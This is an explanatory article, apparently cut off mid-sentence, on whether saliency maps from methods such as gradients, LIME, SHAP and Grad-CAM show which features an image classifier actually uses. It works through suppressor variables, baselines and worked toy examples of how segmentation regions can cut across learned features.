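# Do saliency maps show what an image model uses? Human-chosen regions and learned features

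## What do saliency maps claim, and where do human-chosen regions enter?

A saliency map is a heat map drawn over an image to show which parts mattered to a neural network's prediction. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to one output of the model, and the map usually shows high scores in warm colours and low scores in cool ones. People use these maps to find out why a network made a mistake, or to check that a correct answer did not rest on something irrelevant in the background. Someone has to decide what counts as a part before scoring can start, and images have no obvious division into parts.

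An image classifier is a network that takes in an image's pixels and gives a score to each category on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a brown terrier on a lawn its highest score for "dog", and that this score depends only on how much fine, wavy, brown-and-black fur texture the network detects. The dog's outline and the lawn don't affect the score. A person would divide the photograph into a dog and some grass, but the network computes neither. The fur stops at the dog's nose, eyes and collar, and along the belly it hangs among the blades of grass.

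An attribution method only measures something about what the model responds to, which in this picture is fur texture. But the map it produces can also seem to show what carries information about the label and what a person recognises as a part. The fur carries information about the label, and the lawn may too, if people photograph dogs on lawns more often than they photograph cats there. That would be a fact about photographs, whether or not the network uses it. The parts a person recognises are the dog, the grass and perhaps an ear.

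### Inside the classifier

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the previous layer, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly it responded at each position. The grids get coarser in deeper layers. In VGG, a much-studied network from 2014, the last convolutional layers use 14 by 14 grids. The final layers combine all positions and produce one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores to generate images representing a class.

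A learned feature is a function of the image that the network computes internally and that affects its output, such as the fur measurement. Researchers who inspect networks unit by unit have described many others. *Zoom In*, an article on tracing the connections between units, describes a dog-head detector that the network assembles from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports several floppy-ear detectors in one network, which appear to differ in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings. It also notes that a network may learn abstractions that people have no words for. Existing words can also mislead. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit that seems to detect whiskers pointing left, although its best match among human labels was "cat".

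A learned feature such as a dog-head detector is computed from pixels in several places, and the snout's pixels can also contribute to other features, so learned features are not regions of the picture.

### Scoring single pixels

Simonyan and colleagues also gave one of the earliest recipes for a saliency map of a deep network. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would do as a measure of importance. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but very close to the given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

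$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I$ is an image written as a list of pixel values, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w$ are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, taken at $I_0$, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, in a colour image, the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels.

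A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues also expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this further claim in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Boxes derived from their maps had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though their network had no training on where objects are. This is decent evidence that the maps carry information about location. But a map might catch only the most discriminative part of an object, so they spread the bright pixels into areas of similar colour before drawing the boxes. This step fills in the rest of the object, which the gradient may not have found.

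Single pixels are awkward parts to use, since one brown pixel, for example, isn't enough to identify fur. *Building Blocks* objects that a pixel's meaning depends on other pixels and does not survive a simple change of brightness or contrast.

### Segment, mask, predict, attribute

A second family of methods removes part of the image and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the input to find which parts of a scene the classification depended on. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran a version that moves a grey square 29 pixels wide across a 224-by-224 image three pixels at a time and records the drop in the class probability as the score at the square's centre. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts all such methods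 by how they remove a part, which output they measure, and how they reduce the resulting outputs to one number per part.

Removing one pixel at a time would give the finest map, but Pihlgren and Främling (2024) explain in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that changing a single pixel is unlikely to have much effect, because the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels. For example, erasing one pixel of a hair on the terrier leaves the fur visible. Testing every pixel also takes a lot of computation, since a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 of them. Removing and restoring pixels in groups reduces both problems.

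The best-known method based on groups of pixels is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work on any classifier without access to its internal workings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely used. LIME and its relatives divide the image into regions, mask some of them, run the classifier on the masked images, and use the results to estimate how much each region contributed.

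The first step divides the image into a partition, a set of non-overlapping regions that together cover every pixel. The simplest partition is a grid. A seven-by-seven grid on a 224-by-224-pixel image has squares 32 pixels wide, whose edges don't follow the boundary between the dog and the lawn. More often the regions are superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colour. Two algorithms produce most of the superpixels used.

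SLIC, which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, introduced, starts by placing a chosen number of centres on a regular grid and nudging each one off any edge it happens to sit on. Every pixel then joins the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, where "nearest" combines colour with position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

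In this distance, $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance across the image, $S$ is the original spacing of the centres, and $m$ controls compactness. A large $m$ produces compact, regular regions, while a small $m$ produces ragged ones that follow colour edges closely. Each centre moves to the average of its pixels, and the algorithm then reassigns each pixel to the closest centre. About ten rounds are enough for most images.

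Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and estimates how densely other points surround it. *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*, by Vedaldi and Soatto, describes how the algorithm links each point to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot, which joins all the points into one tree. It then cuts every link longer than a threshold, and the remaining pieces are the regions. The user controls the number of regions only indirectly, through settings such as this threshold. In VLFeat's implementation, the threshold is by default three times the width of the density estimate, according to the *QUICKSHIFT* manual page.

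Neither algorithm uses the classifier. Their designers wanted regions that follow visible boundaries, and Achanta and colleagues graded superpixel methods against outlines that people had drawn on 300 photographs, about ten per photograph. At about 500 superpixels per image, SLIC's borders recovered 82% of the drawn edges and Quickshift's 79%. Human judgement therefore affects the saliency map indirectly, even when nobody draws a region by hand. On the terrier photograph, a good superpixel algorithm will separate brown from green, which is the boundary a person would want, but the edge of the fur follows that boundary only in some places.

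The next step is to mask regions of the image. A network needs a full set of pixel values, so a masked region has to be filled with substitute content, called the baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed regions out, LIME's software by default fills each one with its own average colour, and other methods use blur, random noise, or content that a generative model creates to match the surroundings. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 bird photographs, filled in the area within the bird's exact outline, and ran a standard classifier on the results. The classifier was right on 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with the bird grey, 8.9% with generated background in its place, and 4.4% with noise. A grey silhouette still shows the bird's shape, so masking a region can leave some of its information in the image.

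### From masked images to scores

Number the regions from 1 to $d$. A list $z$ of zeros and ones then describes any masked image, with $z_j = 1$ if region $j$ keeps its own pixels and $z_j = 0$ if it shows the baseline. LIME draws $n$ such lists by tossing a fair coin for every region, runs the network on each masked image, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. In the form that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyse, it looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

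$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The network's output on the $i$-th masked image is $y_i$, and $z_{ij}$ indicates whether region $j$ is visible in that image. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for images closer to the original. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of region $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, discourages large coefficients but has little effect at the usual sample size. A typical run uses 1,000 masked images and about 100 superpixels, and shows the user the five regions with the largest positive scores.

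If all the weights $\pi_i$ are equal and $n$ is large, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for $\beta_j$ reduces to the average output over masked images in which region $j$ is visible, minus the average over those in which it is hidden. The "local" neighbourhood that LIME samples consists of heavily masked images. LIME hides each region with probability one half, so with 100 superpixels almost every sample has between 35 and 65 of them masked. Under the default weighting, an image with half its regions masked still counts about half as much as the original.

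The other common way of turning outputs into scores comes from game theory, where it was a rule for splitting a team's winnings among its members. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the regions could be added to an empty image. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

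$F$ is the set of all regions, $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out region $i$, $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The bracket is how much region $i$ adds to the output when the regions in $S$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

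With two regions, Shapley values can be calculated by hand. Suppose the dog probability is 0.05 when the whole image is masked, 0.55 when only the "dog" region is visible, 0.15 when only the "grass" region is visible, and 0.90 when both are. The dog region adds 0.50 if it is revealed first and 0.75 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.625. The grass region adds 0.10 or 0.35, which averages to 0.225. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference in dog probability between the fully masked image and the full photograph. Each region raises the probability more when the other is already visible, but the Shapley values don't show this interaction because they average over both orders.

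Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the starting value sum to the model's output. Second, a part that is absent from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a part contributes the same or more, whatever else is present, that part's score does not fall. They also showed that LIME's weighted fit yields exactly these values when a particular set of weights replaces LIME's own. This version, Kernel SHAP, is useful because 100 regions have more than $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to try them all. The theorem, often cited as a reason to trust the scores, holds for a given way of translating zeros and ones into images, so someone must first fix the regions and the baseline. It guarantees a fair division among the parts, but not that they were the right parts. Similarly, Telnoff and colleagues argue that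 changing LIME's segmentation changes the explanation problem itself, because the regions determine how many coefficients there are and what each act of masking means.

Saliency methods that don't use segmentation software still depend on a choice of units. Gradient maps use pixels, and class activation maps use the cells of an internal grid. The version that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues proposed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) adds up a late layer's activation maps, weighted by how strongly the class score depends on each, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. For VGG, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each stretched over a 16-by-16 block of a 224-pixel image. The network's architecture sets this grid, but the cells are no closer to being features than regions chosen by a person or a colour algorithm. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that their map easily finds the cat in a photograph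 but leaves unclear why the network called it a *tiger* cat. The stripes showed up only when they combined the map with a pixel-level method.

### Two kinds of error

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, whether or not it looks sensible to people. A map is less faithful when it gives a high score to a part of the image that the model's output does not depend on (false importance), or a low score or none to something the output does depend on (missed influence).

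The grass region's score of 0.225 is an example of false importance. The region included the long hair under the terrier's belly, so masking the region removed some fur along with the lawn. The score is correct for the region as a whole. But a region-based map normally shows one score across every pixel of a region, and nearly all of these pixels are grass, so a viewer will conclude that the network uses the lawn to recognise dogs.

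Ribeiro and colleagues themselves give an example of missed influence, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain that prediction, because the tint covers the whole image. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important region may also score near zero when the baseline, its average colour, closely resembles its actual content. For example, a second classifier might recognise the terrier by its brown colour and ignore texture. Filling the dog with its own average brown would leave that classifier's evidence in place, so the dog would seem not to matter.

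Ribeiro and colleagues accepted the mismatch on purpose. They wanted explanations in units people can understand, "regardless of the actual features used by the model", because a list of hundreds or thousands of internal quantities would be hard to understand. That goal is reasonable. As evidence that such explanations lose little faithfulness to the model, they trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. In that test, however, the units of the explanation and the features of the model were both words, a match that doesn't exist for image classifiers.

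Their image experiment came closer to the real situation. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Before seeing LIME's maps, 12 of 27 graduate students named snow as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may explain some of the change, but hardly all of it. Snow is also an easy case because it covers broad areas in a distinct colour. Superpixels can separate it from the animal, and masking the snow superpixels removes most of what the classifier used. Fur that overlaps with long grass is harder to separate.

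## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

In the husky experiment, the snow was correlated with the label "wolf" and changed the classifier's answer. The lawn behind the terrier may be correlated with the label "dog" without affecting the classifier's score. Other inputs change a model's output although they carry no information about the label, and researchers disagree about whether a high saliency score for such an input is correct.

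### Two standards

Under the functional standard, a model uses a feature if changing the feature changes the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this standard by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish the numbers fed into the model from the real properties those numbers describe. For example, changing the age in a patient's file may change the model's output, although the patient is no older.

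The informational standard requires a statistical association between the feature and the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, express it as a condition on attribution methods, the Statistical Association Property:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$, $y$ is the label, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". A feature is independent of the label if knowing the feature doesn't change the probability of any label. The implication goes only one way, so the property rules out some scores but doesn't determine what any score should be. For example, a useless method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it.

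### An input that only cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs in which the standards conflict. The label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input is the label plus some unrelated noise, $x_1 = z + n$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. The best model subtracts one from the other:

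$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z + n - n = z$$

This model is always right. The input $x_2$ is a suppressor, meaning it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

Suppose $z = 1$ and $n = 5$, so that $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 5$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ adds 6 to the output and $x_2$ subtracts 5 in either order, so their Shapley values are $+6$ and $-5$. If the label were $-1$ and the noise the same, $x_1$ would be 4 and the output $-1$, but the score of $x_2$ would still be $-5$. That score is therefore not evidence against the label $+1$, though a reader could easily take it for strong evidence. The model needs $x_2$ to distinguish the two cases, because a model that used only the sign of $x_1$ would answer $+1$ in both.

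The score for $x_2$ should be $-5$ by the functional standard, because replacing $x_2$ with zero raises the output from 1 to 6. It should be zero by the informational standard.

Lighting can play the same role in photographs. A classifier that recognises a terrier by its brown coat might do better if it compared the coat with the lawn, because dim light darkens both. The lawn's brightness would then affect the dog score even if dogs and cats appeared on lawns equally often. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model diagnoses more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex may then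 wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk.

The example with two inputs is extreme because the noise in them is identical. In the general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the noise in $x_1$ and the noise in $x_2$ have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best model's weights then have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 and the first input has three times as much noise as the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times the size of the informative input's. So showing only the highest-scoring features doesn't reliably remove suppressors.

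Wilming and colleagues worked out formulas for more than a dozen attribution methods on this problem. Gradients, LIME, the usual form of SHAP and integrated gradients (which add up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The methods that give it zero all use statistics of the training data. The simplest, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with identical noise, the output equals $z$ and the noise doesn't vary with $z$, so the score of $x_2$ is zero.

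### The case for each standard

The model $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$. If the sensor that supplies $x_2$ broke and returned zero, the model would start making mistakes, and an engineer would want the attribution scores to show that risk.

Methods that rely on associations in the data can also credit an input that the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Their example concerns versions of the Shapley value that replace a hidden input with an average over plausible values instead of a fixed baseline. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the inputs already revealed. If it reveals $x_2 = 1$ first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, because $x_1$ must also be 1. If it reveals $x_2$ second, the expected output doesn't change. Averaging over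 the two orders gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25, though $x_2$ doesn't affect the model's output. The marginal version averages over all cases, regardless of which inputs have been revealed, and gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional version gave some credit to body mass index, which correlates with the model's inputs but was not one of them.

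They argue that the right version depends on the purpose. In one test, they took a model that predicts whether borrowers will default and set each applicant's features to average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. Predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal scores, so an applicant who wants a different answer from the bank's model needs those scores. In another test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated patients' response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 of them plus noise. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had left out. A biologist choosing which genes to study next would therefore prefer the conditional scores. But these scores do not meet the informational standard, because in the formulas of Wilming and colleagues they too give the suppressor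 a non-zero value.

The argument for the informational standard is based on how people use explanations. A radiologist checks whether the highlighted tissue looks cancerous, and a scientist looks for causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that both take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the label. They give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be subtracting an effect of sex from another input, which makes its output less dependent on sex. An auditor would draw opposite conclusions in the two cases but couldn't distinguish them from the score alone. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can score highly as a suppressor without being a shortcut to the label.

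Haufe and colleagues also make an argument that complicates the functional standard. In the example with identical noise, changing the noise at its source shifts both inputs by the same amount, so the output stays at $z$. Editing $x_2$ alone changes the output. Similarly, a dimmer lamp in the photograph would darken both the coat and the lawn and leave the dog score roughly unchanged, whereas masking the lawn would change the score. Attribution methods edit inputs separately, so they can show a dependence that never appears when the scene itself changes. This seems to me the main disagreement between the two camps, and no experiment can settle it, because both descriptions of the model are true.

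The informational standard can also miss relevant features, because two inputs can together carry information that neither carries alone. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and the label is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of the label, so testing the features one at a time would miss both, even though together they determine the label. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that single-feature association is not enough.

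Their remedy is a Shapley value that uses knowledge of what causes what. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and both the disease and the meal raise the measured blood glucose. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast count against diabetes, since it is another explanation for a high reading. The causal version gives breakfast a value of zero. But this version requires a diagram of the causes, which is easy to draw for breakfast and glucose and much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

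### Testing maps against a known answer

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets to measure how often attribution methods highlight suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images, 64 pixels on a side, containing T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. There are four problems:

- In the linear problem, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
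- The multiplicative problem uses the same shapes and positions, but multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it.
- In the rigid problem, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The backgrounds are independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a background pixel next to a shape then shares much of its noise with the pixels under the shape. The training results suggest that the models used these suppressors. On the linear problem, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise.

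Clark and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model and compared the maps with the true positions of the shapes. One measure was the share of total importance that fell on the shapes. In most cases the maps were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that has no access to the model.

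That result is poor for anyone who wants a map to show where the label information is, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. If a network subtracts nearby background pixels to cancel noise, a high score for those pixels is correct by the functional standard, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The edge detector also had an advantage, since sharp-edged shapes stand out against a smooth background. In the XOR problem, each shape is light or dark equally often in both classes, so no pixel is associated with the label by itself, and a strict single-pixel test would count none as important. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes' pixels as important, because their definition also includes features connected to the label "by construction".

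### Removing suppressors from the map

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal, which extends Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. It starts from a weighted sum that approximates the model near one image, such as the one LIME fits. It then collects training images similar to that image and measures how each input varies with the weighted sum across them:

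$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^\top x$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights from the first step, $\tilde{y}$ is the weighted sum, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable. The covariance and variance give more weight to training images closer to the one under study. An input can have a large weight in $w$ and still get a score near zero if it only cancels something in another input.

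Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, whose local weights always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$. If $d$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance that determines the suppressor's score is

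$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, \tilde{y}) = \sigma^2 (w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0$$

The cancellation is exact only if the neighbourhood is broad enough to have the same covariances as the whole dataset. In the simulation, the suppressor's average score was close to zero, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients gave it substantial importance.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid problems, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on the rigid problem with smoothed noise. One reason for caution is that Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal's settings on validation images so that its maps matched the known answer as closely as possible. They tuned LIME the same way, but several competitors had no settings to tune. Real photographs also have no known answer to tune against.

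They also tested it on real brain scans with artificial lesions, using superpixels as the parts. A network had to classify the lesions as compact or irregular. The table gives the error in position, which measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the share of importance outside them. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Error in position | Importance outside the lesions |
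|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 95.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% |

PatternLocal hardly improved on LIME, and both did worse than the edge detector. But when Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the parts that scored above 0.9 out of 1, PatternLocal had the lowest error in position. They consider this the more realistic comparison because users often look only at the top regions, but the result doesn't support reading the whole map. The method also needs training images that line up with one another, such as brain scans, which rules out collections like holiday photographs.

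### Features that group images

Both standards so far apply to inputs that someone has already listed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, instead start from whole images and look for the differences between them that affect some behaviour, such as a neuron firing or a person answering a question. They call these differences the visual cause of the behaviour.

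In their example, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. It has a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour $T$ more likely, and so does heads on the first coin. A vertical bar therefore helps predict $T$, but painting one into an image doesn't affect $T$, because it doesn't change how the first coin landed.

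Chalupka and colleagues group images in two ways. Images $i$ and $j$ belong to the same observational class if they predict the behaviour equally well, and to the same causal class if they have the same effect on it:

$$P(T \mid I = i) = P(T \mid I = j)$$

$$P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I = i)) = P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I = j))$$

The expression $\mathrm{man}(I = i)$ means that someone changes the pixels to those of image $i$ without intervening on anything else. In the example there are generally four observational classes (no bar, vertical only, horizontal only, both) but only two causal classes, with and without a horizontal bar. The visual cause is the variable whose value is an image's causal class.

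Their Causal Coarsening Theorem says that, in almost all cases, merging observational classes gives the causal classes, without splitting any. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a vertical bar alone and a horizontal bar alone predicting $T$ with precisely the same probability. An experimenter can therefore test one image from each observational class instead of every image. Chalupka and colleagues used the theorem to train a network that edits images to switch the behaviour on or off. About 40% of its edits failed at first, but only about 6% failed after 20 rounds of testing the edits and retraining. By then the network had learned to change horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones. The experiment shows that the procedure can work on small synthetic images with a known cause, but not that it would find the causes of behaviour in ordinary photographs.

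The classes divide the set of all possible images, whereas a segmentation divides the pixel positions within one image. For example, in black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, the feature "more than half the pixels are dark" sorts the $2^{100}$ possible images into two groups, but no region of any image contains it. An image with 60 dark pixels loses the feature if any ten of them turn white. Suppose a model detects exactly this feature, and the image is cut into quarters with 15 dark pixels each. With a white baseline, the model responds only when all four quarters are visible, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. These scores are correct, but nobody could tell from the evenly coloured map that the model counts dark pixels.

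Several features can also occupy the same pixels. Chalupka and colleagues mention an image whose average brightness causes a behaviour, while its shapes are only correlated with that behaviour. Masking a region usually changes both the brightness and the shapes. To test brightness alone, an experimenter has to find a brighter or darker image with the same shapes, and sometimes there isn't one.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they show people pictures of an eye or a mouth to find out what a neuron responds to. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2016), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt ask what happens if such candidate features "do not line up cleanly with the actually relevant features". They suggest recording responses to a broad range of images and grouping the images by response. In a simulation with 10,000 images and 100 neurons, this method recovered the four correct groups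 without anyone specifying them in advance.

An image classifier's output depends only on the image, so no hidden variable can confound the two, and the observational and causal classes coincide. The visual cause of the output is then the output itself, so the theory doesn't identify the features that the network computes along the way. Finding those features requires looking inside the network.

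Thinking of features as functions of the whole input removes much of the conflict over suppressors. In the example with identical noise, the model computes one feature, $x_1 - x_2$. The output depends on this feature, which matches the label perfectly, so it is important by both standards. The conflict appears only when a method divides the credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Unless otherwise stated, "use" below has the functional sense. A model uses a feature if changing that feature in the input, while keeping other features as fixed as possible, changes the output. The model uses $x_2$ in this sense, so the score of $-5$ is not false importance, although the score is not evidence about the label.

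## What happens to importance scores when regions cut across learned features?

A model with only four input pixels is small enough to work out every score by hand. Suppose the pixels are in a row, each is either light (1) or dark (0), and all four are light in the image under study. Masking a pixel sets it to the baseline, 0. A segmentation divides the row into region A (pixels 1 and 2) and region B (pixels 3 and 4). The table gives the scores for three models whose formulas show exactly which pixels each one uses.

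| Model | Shapley values of pixels 1 to 4 | Shapley values of A and B | Drop in output when only A is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12\,x_2x_3$ | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 12 |
| $10\,x_1 - 10\,x_2$ | 10, −10, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $10\max(x_1, x_3)$ | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 0 |

### A feature that crosses a border

The model $12\,x_2x_3$ responds only when pixels 2 and 3 are both light, so its one feature lies across the border between the regions. The output is 0 if only one region is visible, because pixel 3 is dark when only A is visible and pixel 2 is dark when only B is. With both visible, the output is 12. Whichever region is added second therefore adds 12, so each region averages 6 over the two orders. By the same reasoning, pixels 2 and 3 get 6 each, and pixels 1 and 4 get 0 because they never change the output.

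The region scores are correct, but LIME assigns a superpixel's score to every pixel inside it, as Agarwal and Nguyen describe. Pixels 1 and 4 then look as important as the two the model uses. This is false importance, as with the lawn in the terrier photograph. Dividing each region's 6 between its two pixels wouldn't help, because all four pixels would still have equal scores.

Putting pixels 2 and 3 in one region would give that region a score of 12 and the other pixels 0, but choosing that segmentation requires knowing the feature in advance. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes another remedy, the Owen value, which keeps each region's total and divides it among the region's pixels with a second round of Shapley values. Pixel 2 would receive all of region A's 6, and pixel 1 would receive nothing. This requires masking pixels separately within each region, which regions were partly meant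 to avoid.

The even split between A and B also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients give each input one half when the baseline is (0, 0), but give the first input 0 and the second 1 when the baseline is (1, 0). Similarly, if the software masked region A by filling it with light pixels, masking A would change nothing and B would get the full 12.

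### Influences that cancel

The model $10\,x_1 - 10\,x_2$ is a very simple edge detector that measures the contrast between two neighbouring pixels. Its output here is 0 because both pixels are light. Masking region A darkens both, so the output stays at 0 and A gets a score of 0. Region B also gets 0 because the model ignores it, so the map is blank. But darkening pixel 2 alone would raise the output to 10. The map omits the influence of each pixel, and no way of averaging over masked images can recover it if the two pixels are always masked or shown together.

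LIME has the same weakness on larger images. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's score for a superpixel is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Positive and negative influences within a superpixel therefore tend to cancel.

Users sometimes want scores to cancel. In the earlier suppressor example, the two inputs scored +6 and −5. Treated as one unit, they score 1, which matches the model's output. By the same reasoning, region A's score of 0 correctly reflects the lack of contrast inside it. But B also scores 0, for a different reason, so a viewer can't tell that changing part of A would matter and changing part of B would not.

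### Regions that can replace each other

The third model gives 10 if pixel 1 or pixel 3 is light. Masking A leaves pixel 3 light and masking B leaves pixel 1 light, so the output stays at 10 both times. A method that removes one region at a time, such as the sliding grey square, would find no effect anywhere. The same could happen with a photograph of a dog with two floppy ears if the classifier needed to detect only one.

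Shapley values avoid this error because they also count what a region adds when the other is missing. Whichever region is added first raises the output by 10 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each region 5. LIME with equal weights also gives each region 5, since the output is always 10 when A is visible and averages 5 when A is hidden. But coloring the pixels by these scores still makes pixels 2 and 4 look important.

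The scores also don't show that either region would be enough, because the model $10\,x_1x_3$, which needs both pixels, gives A and B the same scores of 5 and 5. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that a region with a high average contribution may duplicate another region, while a different region may be decisive only in one particular combination.

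### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

An interaction is an effect on the output that a set of pixels or regions has jointly and that no smaller subset has. For two regions it is

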